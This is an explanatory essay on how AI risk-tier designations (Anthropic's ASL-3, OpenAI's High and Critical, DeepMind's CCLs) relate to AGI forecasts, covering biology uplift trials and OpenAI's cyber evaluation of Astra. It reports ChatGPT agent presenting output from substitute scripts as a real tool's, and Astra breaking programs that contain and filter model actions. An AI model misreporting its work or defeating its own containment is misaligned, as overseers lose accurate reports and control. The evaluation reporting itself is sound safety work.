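# What AI Safety Level activations and high-risk designations show about progress toward AGI

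## What is a risk tier, and what does an AGI forecast predict?

A risk tier is a level in an AI developer's safety policy that ties a dangerous capability to required safeguards. The companies that build the most capable AI models publish these policies, which commit them to adding precautions as their models grow more dangerous. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, activated its AI Safety Level 3 tier in May 2025. Two months later OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, treated a new product as "High" in biological and chemical capability. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out cyber capability at its "Critical" tier in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

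Forecasters, journalists and lawmakers sometimes treat risk-tier announcements as evidence of how close the world is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work. Whether they are right to do so depends on what a developer has to establish before it assigns a tier, and on what a forecaster is predicting when she gives a date for AGI.

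### How a threshold policy works

A policy of this kind covers only the dangers that its developer thinks worth planning for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers a harm only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (roughly, out of reach without advanced AI) and either instantaneous or irremediable. The blogger Zvi disagrees with these conditions in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Tiers are an incomplete measure of progress because a model can improve a great deal in areas that no tier covers. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved the risk of persuasion out of the policy and left it to other rules, so a model could now become far more persuasive without changing tier.

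The developer then states a capability threshold, the ability that would make the danger serious. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 2026 has one threshold for AI that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential and to use them. A model reaches a separate threshold, for weapons that do not yet exist, if a well-funded team could use it instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred world-leading specialists. Both thresholds concern what is usually called uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet.

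Developers cannot ethically test for uplift by asking a novice to build a weapon with a model's help, so they test for stand-ins, such as the model's knowledge of biology or a novice's success at harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. They also try to elicit the model's best performance. For OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), testers trained a "helpful-only" version of the model, among other methods, so that refusals would not hide its abilities. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound, since someone with more time or a better method might get more out of the model. Scores can also overstate ability, as when a model that browses the internet looks up an answer that the testers wanted it to work out.

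Inferring from a test score that a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires further assumptions. OpenAI, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), concedes that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make one. In the post that introduced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic has a similar problem outside biology. In February, it wrote on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) that ruling out one of its thresholds for AI research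 had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like".

When test results are inconclusive, both companies lean towards the higher tier. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in May 2025, the company could keep a model under its ordinary safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In July 2025, OpenAI took a similar approach to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and runs programs on a user's behalf. It applied its High safeguards without definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, which is its definition of High in that domain. A tier is a precautionary designation when the developer applies it because it cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's August 2026 designation of Astra was also precautionary.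 *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) based it on a few days of internal evaluations and on experts' assessments. Anyone who reads a tier announcement therefore has to find out whether the developer demonstrated a capability or only could not rule it out.

The last element is the safeguards, which protect against misuse of the product and theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run the model. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include classifiers (automated filters that block dangerous exchanges), special access for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security controls. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are strong enough and advises the company's leadership, which can delay a release, limit who may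 use the model, or turn features off. A change of tier is therefore a decision about precautions, and their cost affects how readily a developer will make it. Anthropic reports that it could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost. That makes it easier for a company to be cautious than if the higher tier required it to stop work.

### The names that the developers use

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are numbered sets of safeguards, although people commonly apply the numbers to models, as in "an ASL-3 model". ASL-3 safeguards are stricter than ASL-2 safeguards and are meant for more capable models. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details once it knew more about what such models could do. Since February 2026, it has based its policy on arguments for safety instead of levels, but "ASL-3 protections" is still the name of a package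 of measures.

OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a model at Critical could open unprecedented ones. High requires sufficient safeguards before deployment, and Critical also requires them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. OpenAI sets the levels separately for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for AI self-improvement, so describing a model as High is incomplete without naming the domain. According to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, High in biology triggers both security controls and, for a public release, safeguards against misuse, whereas High in self-improvement triggers only security controls.

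Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Its Frontier Safety Framework defines a CCL as a level of capability at which a model, without countermeasures, could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. There are separate CCLs for misuse, for instance in weapons development and cyberattacks, and for AI that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind also runs early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching a CCL. Unlike OpenAI, it uses "Critical" for all its thresholds, including ones that correspond more closely to OpenAI's High.

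### What a timeline forecast predicts

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated AI milestone is reached. The forecaster estimates the chance that the milestone arrives by 2030, by 2040, and so on, and may leave some chance that it never does. The single year in a headline is usually the median, the date by which she thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. Some medians are conditional, meaning that the forecaster assumes the milestone will arrive by some date, say 2100, before estimating when. This makes the median earlier than it would be if she included the chance that it won't.

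AGI milestones concern what a system can do, whereas transformative AI is defined by an effect on the economy and society comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The two could therefore arrive at different times. A system with general abilities might take years to change the economy if it were expensive or if firms were slow to reorganise around it. AI that was excellent at research but poor at much else might transform the economy before people agreed that it was general.

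Definitions of AGI vary despite the shared name. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests), used a demanding definition in its 2026 survey. To count as AGI, an AI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in even one would disqualify it.

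Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts events, has a long-running question about the "first general AI system". Its definition is odder than the Institute's but easier to check. One unified system must pass as human during two hours of conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. It must also assemble a scale model of a car from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware. It must average 90% accuracy on exam questions across dozens of subjects, with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems of job-interview difficulty at the first attempt.

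The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, predicts dates for several AI milestones. An early one is the "automated coder", an AI that can do all the coding work of a company trying to build AGI. The group tracks this milestone, which is not a definition of AGI, because it expects an automated coder to speed up the research that leads to AGI.

These milestones can arrive in almost any order. A system that could replace every programmer at an AI company would count as an automated coder, but it would not meet the Metaculus criteria if it couldn't do physical tasks. A system that passed all the Metaculus tests would still fall short of the Institute's standard if it were a mediocre lawyer or manager. And a system that outperformed the best professionals at every desk job would fail the Metaculus question if it couldn't build the car. A forecaster can therefore consistently give an early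 date for one milestone and a much later date for another, and two forecasters whose dates differ by a decade may be answering different questions. A forecast such as "AGI by 2032" is hard to interpret without its definition of AGI.

The choice of AGI definition matters because current systems are much better at well-specified tasks than at whole jobs. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July 2026 review by the 80,000 Hours podcast host Rob Wiblin, gives an example of each. On GDPval, an OpenAI test made up of well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions, graders prefer the human's answer to that of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time. The graders are themselves AI systems, and a human panel might be less generous. The other example is a real café in Stockholm that a firm called Andon Labs put an AI system in charge of. The system hired two baristas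 and arranged the electricity and broadband, but it also forgot to order food on some days, invented a floor plan for an official application, and ran the café's bank balance down from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Wiblin points out that most new cafés opened by humans also fail, so the comparison is not entirely damning. Still, someone who takes AGI to mean success at well-specified tasks will think it is nearly here, while someone who takes it to mean doing whole jobs will not. Wiblin lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

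### One harm or many abilities

A developer assigns a risk tier by judging whether a model could contribute to one specific harm. A forecaster decides whether an AGI milestone has arrived by judging how broad a system's abilities are and how strong they are across that breadth. These judgements overlap because a generally better model tends to be better at biology and hacking too, but the threshold for a tier depends on the harm. The biology thresholds depend on what a would-be attacker lacks today. A model that is still weak at most other work may be able to supply sustained technical advice, but even a very capable model may not help much if the attacker lacks hands-on laboratory skill.

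Risk tiers and AGI forecasts overlap most where the dangerous capability is AI research itself. Anthropic considers that threshold met if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if automation appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Some forecasters predict dates for similar events. But Anthropic can declare the threshold met based partly on what it expects to happen. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic did so on the basis of future models and its overall rate of progress.

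For the other tiers, suppose a company built a program whose only ability was to look at a novice's failed attempt to grow a dangerous virus and explain, as an experienced virologist would, what had gone wrong and what to try next. If its advice were good enough, the program would reach OpenAI's High level in biology and the lower of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds, which concerns people with basic technical training. The safeguards each company ties to its threshold would then be appropriate. But no forecaster would call the program AGI, and its existence would be no reason to expect AGI sooner.

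Inferring a high risk tier from AGI is much safer than the reverse. An AI that met the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI would outperform most virologists at their desk work and most security engineers at nearly all of their work. Such a system should already be past the biology and cyber thresholds, probably by a wide margin.

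## What did Anthropic establish when it activated ASL-3 in May 2025?

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the generally less capable Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day. It put Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used for a release before, and kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, the baseline for all its models until then. Anthropic's claim was much narrower than the name ASL-3 suggests, since it did not say that Opus 4 had reached the third level on a scale of danger.

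In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which reports the tests run before their release, adds that the company could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 posed the risks that ASL-3 guards against. The company had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4 and had determined that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3. It left open whether Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold for weapons, which at the time covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

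ASL-4 seemed a long way off. Anthropic had defined the weapons threshold for it as the ability to substantially help a moderately well-funded state programme that already has expert teams, for example by designing new weapons. But it had not yet specified the ASL-4 safeguards, which later caused some dispute.

### The burden of proof

Anthropic had decided in advance how to handle doubtful cases. To keep a model at ASL-2, it had to make a positive case that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold, even if outsiders with moderate resources improved it after release. It had to map the ways someone might use the model to cause a catastrophe and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It had to try as hard as a realistic attacker would to get the model's best performance, and estimate informally how far the scores might rise before the next round of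 testing.

If Anthropic could not make the case that a model was below the threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" it. It would apply the ASL-3 safeguards and check separately that the model did not need ASL-4. In a footnote, Anthropic warned that there might be a "substantial period" when its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction. Under this rule, Anthropic may have to raise a model's tier because it has run out of tests that the model fails.

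Anthropic divides its tests into "rule-out" and "rule-in" evaluations, and for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 it concentrated on ruling out. If a model does badly on a rule-out test, Anthropic can be confident that it lacks the dangerous ability. If it does well, Anthropic loses one reason for that confidence, but hasn't shown that the danger is real. Showing that takes a rule-in test, which has a higher bar, usually involves a trial with human volunteers, and is harder to run.

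Anthropic had also leaned towards ASL-3 before Opus 4 was ready. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold to stay at ASL-2, but it had shown some improvement on tests that stand in for weapons work. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company then decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted them working before it needed them, and it expected the first attempt to need improvement. Opus 4's clearly better scores then gave the company a reason to keep to that decision. The activation date therefore depended partly on Anthropic's preparations, so it does not simply mark when a Claude model became more dangerous.

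At first, the classifiers screened only for help with biological weapons. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the computers that held the model's weights. It said it might remove or adjust these protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the ASL-3 threshold.

### What the biology tests found

The threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic's own tests almost all covered biology, where it thought the consequences would be largest. It ran no chemical tests of its own and left nuclear and radiological tests to a partnership with the US government. It measured a model's help as the improvement over what people could have done with the tools available in 2023.

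The most direct test was a planning exercise in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a rubric that covered the key steps. The internet group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Uplift, the ratio of a group's score to the internet group's, was 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. On the same rubric, Sonnet 3.7's uplift had been 1.53×, slightly below Sonnet 4's and far below Opus 4's.

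According to Anthropic's analysis, an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable, and 5× or more would add significantly to it. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8×, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out ASL-3. That seems reasonable with groups this small. The scores of the internet group and the Opus 4 group each had a margin of 13 percentage points, so the uplift could range from about 1.3× to 6.3× if both scores were at the ends of their margins.

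The trial could clear a model or leave it in doubt, but it could hardly have given a clear positive result. Because the internet group scored 25%, even perfect plans from the other group would have produced an uplift of only 4×, short of the 5× threshold. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a raw uplift of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. Anthropic also warned that writing a plan is a much weaker test than carrying it out, which takes materials, persistence and practical skill. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure.

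Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also red-teamed the models, holding long conversations with them over three days to look for places where a model could get an attacker past a difficulty. The test had no pass mark. The specialists reported on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. For Opus 4, they noted substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process. They found some improvement in Sonnet 4, but not enough to matter, and thought it performed much like Sonnet 3.7. Both new models still made critical errors that would have stopped many would-be attackers. Several of Anthropic's outside testers said Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before, though this judgement is hard for outsiders to evaluate.

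Opus 4 exceeded Anthropic's cutoff for ruling in the ASL-3 ability on one of two long virology tasks. In each task, which involved a different pathogen, the model used software tools to design genetic sequences and write laboratory protocols over many steps. Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the ability, a score above 80% as ruling it in, and anything between as a reason to test further. Opus 4's best of five attempts scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%. Both models did better than Sonnet 3.7, and most of the gain came from designing sequences, which is done on a computer. Anthropic did not conclude from one best-of-five score just above the cutoff that Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold itself.

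Elsewhere in biology the new models had improved little or not at all:

- On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat the experts on 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7. The bar was 27. Anthropic considered the scores unreliable because people had to mark the answers by hand.
- On a multiple-choice test of virology with images, Opus 4 did slightly better than Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 slightly worse. All three beat the average expert, who scores 22.1%, so the test could no longer rule anything out.
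- On four sets of questions about laboratory work, Opus 4 matched or beat the human baseline in three and fell well short in the fourth, which was about reading scientific figures. The bar was to match people on all four.
- When a test called for DNA designs that would both work and get past the screening used by companies that make DNA to order, no model managed both at once.

The evidence against ASL-4 was similar. On questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, Opus 4 scored 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 had scored 0.41, a difference well within the margin of error. Anthropic gave this result little weight, partly because nobody had established what score would be worrying. On four of six computational tasks in pathogen analysis, every model scored clearly below the rule-out threshold. A bioengineering expert who spent two days with Opus 4 found that it could help a specialist in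 at least one place but was about as capable as Sonnet 3.7 without its safeguards. Opus 4 had thus improved at tasks that might help a novice but was about as useful to an expert as Sonnet 3.7.

Anthropic left Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 after weighing all the evidence together, but someone applying its rule more strictly might have put it under ASL-3 along with Opus 4. In the planning exercise and in Deloitte's view, Sonnet 4 was close to Sonnet 3.7, which had already been judged safe enough. But both its scores on the long virology tasks fell in the range where Anthropic's own scheme called for further evaluation, and the planning exercise used an earlier version that was probably weaker than the one released. Anthropic planned more testing and did not expect it to change the outcome. It also wrote that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach" the levels that would worry it, which is a generous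 description of a 63.5% score when the thresholds are 50% and 80%.

### Later evidence from the laboratory

None of these tests involved anyone doing laboratory work. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) explained why the company still thought the danger plausible. It argued that a good enough model, unlike a website, might help someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure. It also reported that people who planned with the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer critical failures than those with only the internet.

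The objection Anthropic took most seriously was about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up by doing and rarely write down, such as how a healthy dish of cells looks. If novices can't acquire that knowledge, a model's advice won't help them much. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial with eight people, some using Claude and some using only the internet, and saw no sign of uplift. But both groups did surprisingly well on fairly basic protocols, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many experts had said. Eight people were too few to settle the question, so the company was co-sponsoring a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, with the pandemic-prevention charity Sentinel Bio.

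Those two organisations helped fund a trial reported the following February in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, included Opus 4 from the start, and had their safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones.

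Hong and colleagues' preregistered main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant. The AI group came closest to a clear advantage in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, that gap was larger and statistically significant, and the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

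The trial's null result is weak evidence against an effect. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the central tasks. Experts and superforecasters, surveyed separately, had predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and so few people in either group finished them that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

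The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not registered beforehand. Their estimate was that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as common, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI therefore probably helped somewhat, but it may have made no difference or even done harm, and it is unlikely to have made success much more than two and a half times as common. The results were more favourable for the smaller steps within the tasks. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the internet group, so the models seem to have helped people get started and get further, even where they did not finish.

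The 1.4× compares how often people succeeded at a practical laboratory task, while the 2.53× from Anthropic's planning exercise compares marks for a written plan. The figures also involve different models, because laboratory participants could choose among several, so they are not directly comparable. Still, the difference is in the direction one would expect if a good plan is easier to get from a model than good results at the bench.

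Some of the laboratory results support this. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Opus 4 had improved most at the sequence-design part of Anthropic's long virology tasks. The difference may come from who used the model and how. Anthropic's engineers had equipped Opus 4 with specialist software and refined their prompts after each failure, while the novices had a chat window and four hours of general training. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, and people who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells.

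Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. A determined attacker might be more practised at getting help from a model, or might have better tools built around it. On the other hand, participants did not have to do some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one continuous project. The results make it less likely that Opus 4 gave novices a dramatic advantage. They are not the strong evidence of inability that Anthropic's policy required for a return to ASL-2, because the credible interval is wide and the models' users were inexperienced. A forecaster can treat the trial as a reason to think that Opus 4 was probably below the threshold, but that is much less useful to a company that has promised to act as though the threshold has been passed until it can show otherwise.

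### Autonomy and general ability

The parts of the system card most relevant to AGI are the tests of whether the models could do software engineering and AI research on their own. Anthropic's policy set an early checkpoint at the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model would reach a higher threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. This threshold is far closer to AGI than the weapons threshold is, although it still concerns one kind of job at one company.

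Opus 4's results on the checkpoint were mixed. It solved an average of 16.6 of 42 real software problems that would each take an engineer more than an hour, short of the bar of more than half. On the other task, writing an efficient program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file, 15 of its 46 attempts were good enough, above the bar of 20%. Anthropic concluded that this second task had become too easy to rule anything out.

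Opus 4 made large gains on some of the harder tests for AI R&D-4. In its best run, it made a piece of low-level code about 73 times faster, compared with about 16 times for Sonnet 3.7, but this was still below the bar for the most difficult version of the task. It sped up the training of a small language model by an average of 3×, below the 4× bar set by an expert's solution. When it wrote a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, its programs passed 64% of the basic tests and only 9% of the advanced ones, and the bar was 90%.

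Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.365 on a second group of tests, which were scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. The older Sonnet 3.7 had scored 0.440. A score below 0.6 ruled out AI R&D-4. Anthropic suspected that part of the drop came from prompts it had tuned for Sonnet 3.7, which is plausible. It also asked four of its technical staff, who had each spent more than two hours trying Opus 4 on their work, whether the model could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher. None thought it could. Four people are a small sample, but their answer agreed with the test scores, and Anthropic did not move to a higher tier.

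Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on the same day, and comparing them shows how little the safety tier depended on general ability. Sonnet 4 solved 15.4 of the 42 software problems, about one fewer than Opus 4, and each model solved 22 of 39 public hacking challenges. Opus 4 was stronger overall and clearly ahead on some of the optimisation tasks, but these scores would not have predicted that only Opus 4 would get a new class of safeguards. That difference came from the planning exercise, the long virology tasks and the opinions of biosecurity specialists.

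The activation was good evidence that Opus 4 had improved on a particular set of biology tasks. It was also evidence that Anthropic could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards, as it had done for Sonnet 3.7. The autonomy tests, which had not triggered any new safeguards, were better evidence of how close Claude was to doing a skilled person's whole job.

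## What evidence stood behind OpenAI's High and Critical designations?

OpenAI had weaker evidence for its first High designation, given to ChatGPT agent in biology and chemistry, than Anthropic had for activating ASL-3. Anthropic had at least seen a clear improvement from one model to the next in its planning exercise, whereas ChatGPT agent did about as well on most biology tests as o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had not designated High. When OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026, its evidence included working attacks on real software.

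### ChatGPT agent and o3

OpenAI admitted that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help novices, which is the threshold for High in biology. None of the seven biological evaluations it listed for the launch gave novices the model and measured how they did, which is the direct way to get such evidence. In the closest one, seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version, then rated how much it would help people at various skill levels.

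On average, the experts rated the model's success at about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried. Its biological advice came close to a specialist's, but it was less reliable at carrying out tasks itself, such as operating design software. They expected it to most help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. They thought a beginner would still need practical skill and judgement, and that some of the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months and thousands of dollars. They worried most about persistent, resourceful novices. These are seven people's opinions about what others could do, and in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, experts overestimated how many novices would succeed, with or without AI.

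ChatGPT agent's test scores were barely different from its predecessors'. On virology questions with images, it did no better than earlier models, all of which beat the average human score. On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, every model beat the 80th-percentile PhD scientist, who scored 63%, but none reached the 80% that experts scored when OpenAI took their most common answer to each question. ChatGPT agent got the best score of the models on a test of finding errors in published laboratory protocols, but still fell short of the median scientist's 42%. OpenAI had earlier published a score of 43% for o3 on that test, but lowered it after further work on contamination.

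SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, tested the agent independently and found that it performed at roughly o3's level on tasks that did not require gathering and comparing several sources. For example, the agent got 15 virology questions wrong that o3 also usually got wrong. The agent did better than o3 when searching the literature helped. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on finding particular publications, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio's virologists also found that it cited obscure papers more accurately than earlier models and could handle a request with many parts in one go. But when it failed to install some design software, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the real tool's.

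The product was new mainly because it gave a model from o3's family these tools and the ability to research a question over many steps. OpenAI explained the change of tier by saying that its previous models were "already on the cusp" of High, and that several individually minor gains could together carry a model across the threshold. This reasoning is sensible, because a developer that only asks whether each release is much more dangerous than the last can answer no every time and still end up well past the threshold.

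Because of this reasoning, the date of the designation shows very little about progress. OpenAI's models had approached High over several releases without changing tier. The design of the policy made the change look even more abrupt. Zvi points out that the first version of the Preparedness Framework had four levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical, and that the second version, from April 2025, kept only High and Critical. He thinks the lower levels were useful for thinking about how capable a model was. Without them, a model just below High had no tier of its own. OpenAI publicly described in June 2025 how it was preparing for models that approached the threshold, but no change of tier marked that progress.

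A forecaster who moved her AGI date forward in July 2025 because an OpenAI model had "become High" would have been responding mostly to abilities that o3 already had. If she had been following o3's scores, she should have learned from the announcement that tools and web research add something in biology, and that OpenAI had become more cautious.

### GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI applied the same precautionary High designation to GPT-5 in biology and chemistry when it released the model in August 2025. In February 2026 it extended the designation to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, again as a precaution. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about preparing its next flagship for release, the company has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since then. Later models tend to keep a precautionary designation, because a developer that could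 not rule out a threshold for one model will rarely be able to do so for a stronger one. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest OpenAI model before Astra, was designated High in both domains.

### What OpenAI could not rule out in August 2026

A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in either of two ways. The first is to find previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") and develop working exploits, which are attacks that use those flaws, at all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. Hardened systems have added layers of defence, so an attacker often needs to chain several flaws together. The second way is to devise and carry out a novel cyberattack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. One successful attack on a single well-defended program would not meet the first condition, and neither would several such attacks guided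 by an expert.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, and it published no scores. Three days later, Help Net Security's news report *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical.

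OpenAI nevertheless acted at once. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent, and promised that government agencies and safety organisations would test it. The company compared this with June 2025, when it prepared safeguards as its models approached High in biology. Based on how that turned out, one might have expected Astra to stay at "cannot rule out" for a year or more.

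### How the August warning became a finding

It stayed there for 25 days. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that it believed Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Two days later it released the model along with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which contains most of the evidence.

Some of that evidence comes from automated benchmarks such as ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into attacks. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI discounted the result because Astra might have learned about these flaws in training. OpenAI reports that in one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but succeeded with a different one it recalled from 2024.

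OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still produced working attacks much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, using far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which contamination cannot explain. In another internal test, OpenAI gave the models 22 programs of the kind it uses to contain and filter its models' actions, nearly all with flaws unknown to the public. Astra broke 10 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one.

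These results are strong evidence that Astra was a large step up from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the definition of Critical concerns hardened systems in the real world. To test Astra on such systems, OpenAI's security experts had it work on a widely used browser and the kernel (the core) of an operating system. They gave it a goal, the source code, some standard tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (further instances of the model that work on parts of the problem). The experts could step in for safety and to check results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

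Astra had a working chain of exploits against the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that the version they had supplied lacked some of the public release's protections and asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. The finished chain escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine when the browser opened a file. Astra needed less than 12 hours to find new flaws in the operating system and use one to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers and withheld the product names, which is responsible but means that outsiders cannot yet check the claim.

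Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI systems, did the outside testing. On its set of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One of these zero-days let a user without an account read and change any data in a widely used database system. Irregular also ran ten longer attack scenarios. Astra solved nine of them at least once, three more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and its average success rate was 59%, which was 32 percentage points higher. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token.

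Irregular also reported that Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target, and that neither model solved any of the seven challenges in its hardest class. This is in tension with OpenAI's finding, because the definition depends on what counts as "hardened". Irregular and OpenAI may use the word differently. Irregular's test environments also had no public internet access, while OpenAI's experts gave Astra access to the web. Irregular's results are compatible with OpenAI's conclusion but do not independently confirm it.

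"Without human intervention" is well supported, given how strictly OpenAI limited its experts. "Many" is the least supported part of the definition. OpenAI's experts describe successes against one browser and one operating system, and Irregular's successes cover more products but not the best-defended ones. Extending these results to many systems is a reasonable inference, because OpenAI treats its evaluations as a lower bound, and a model that breaks a hardened browser in 41 hours will probably break other things with more time. A stricter reader could still say that OpenAI had shown the right kind of ability but not how widely it extends. Either way, OpenAI made a positive claim and backed it with demonstrations, which it did not have for ChatGPT agent.

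The tier describes what Astra can do when its safeguards allow it, but most users get a much more restricted version. In OpenAI's tests of whether the safeguards hinder security professionals, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, a setting for vetted defenders.

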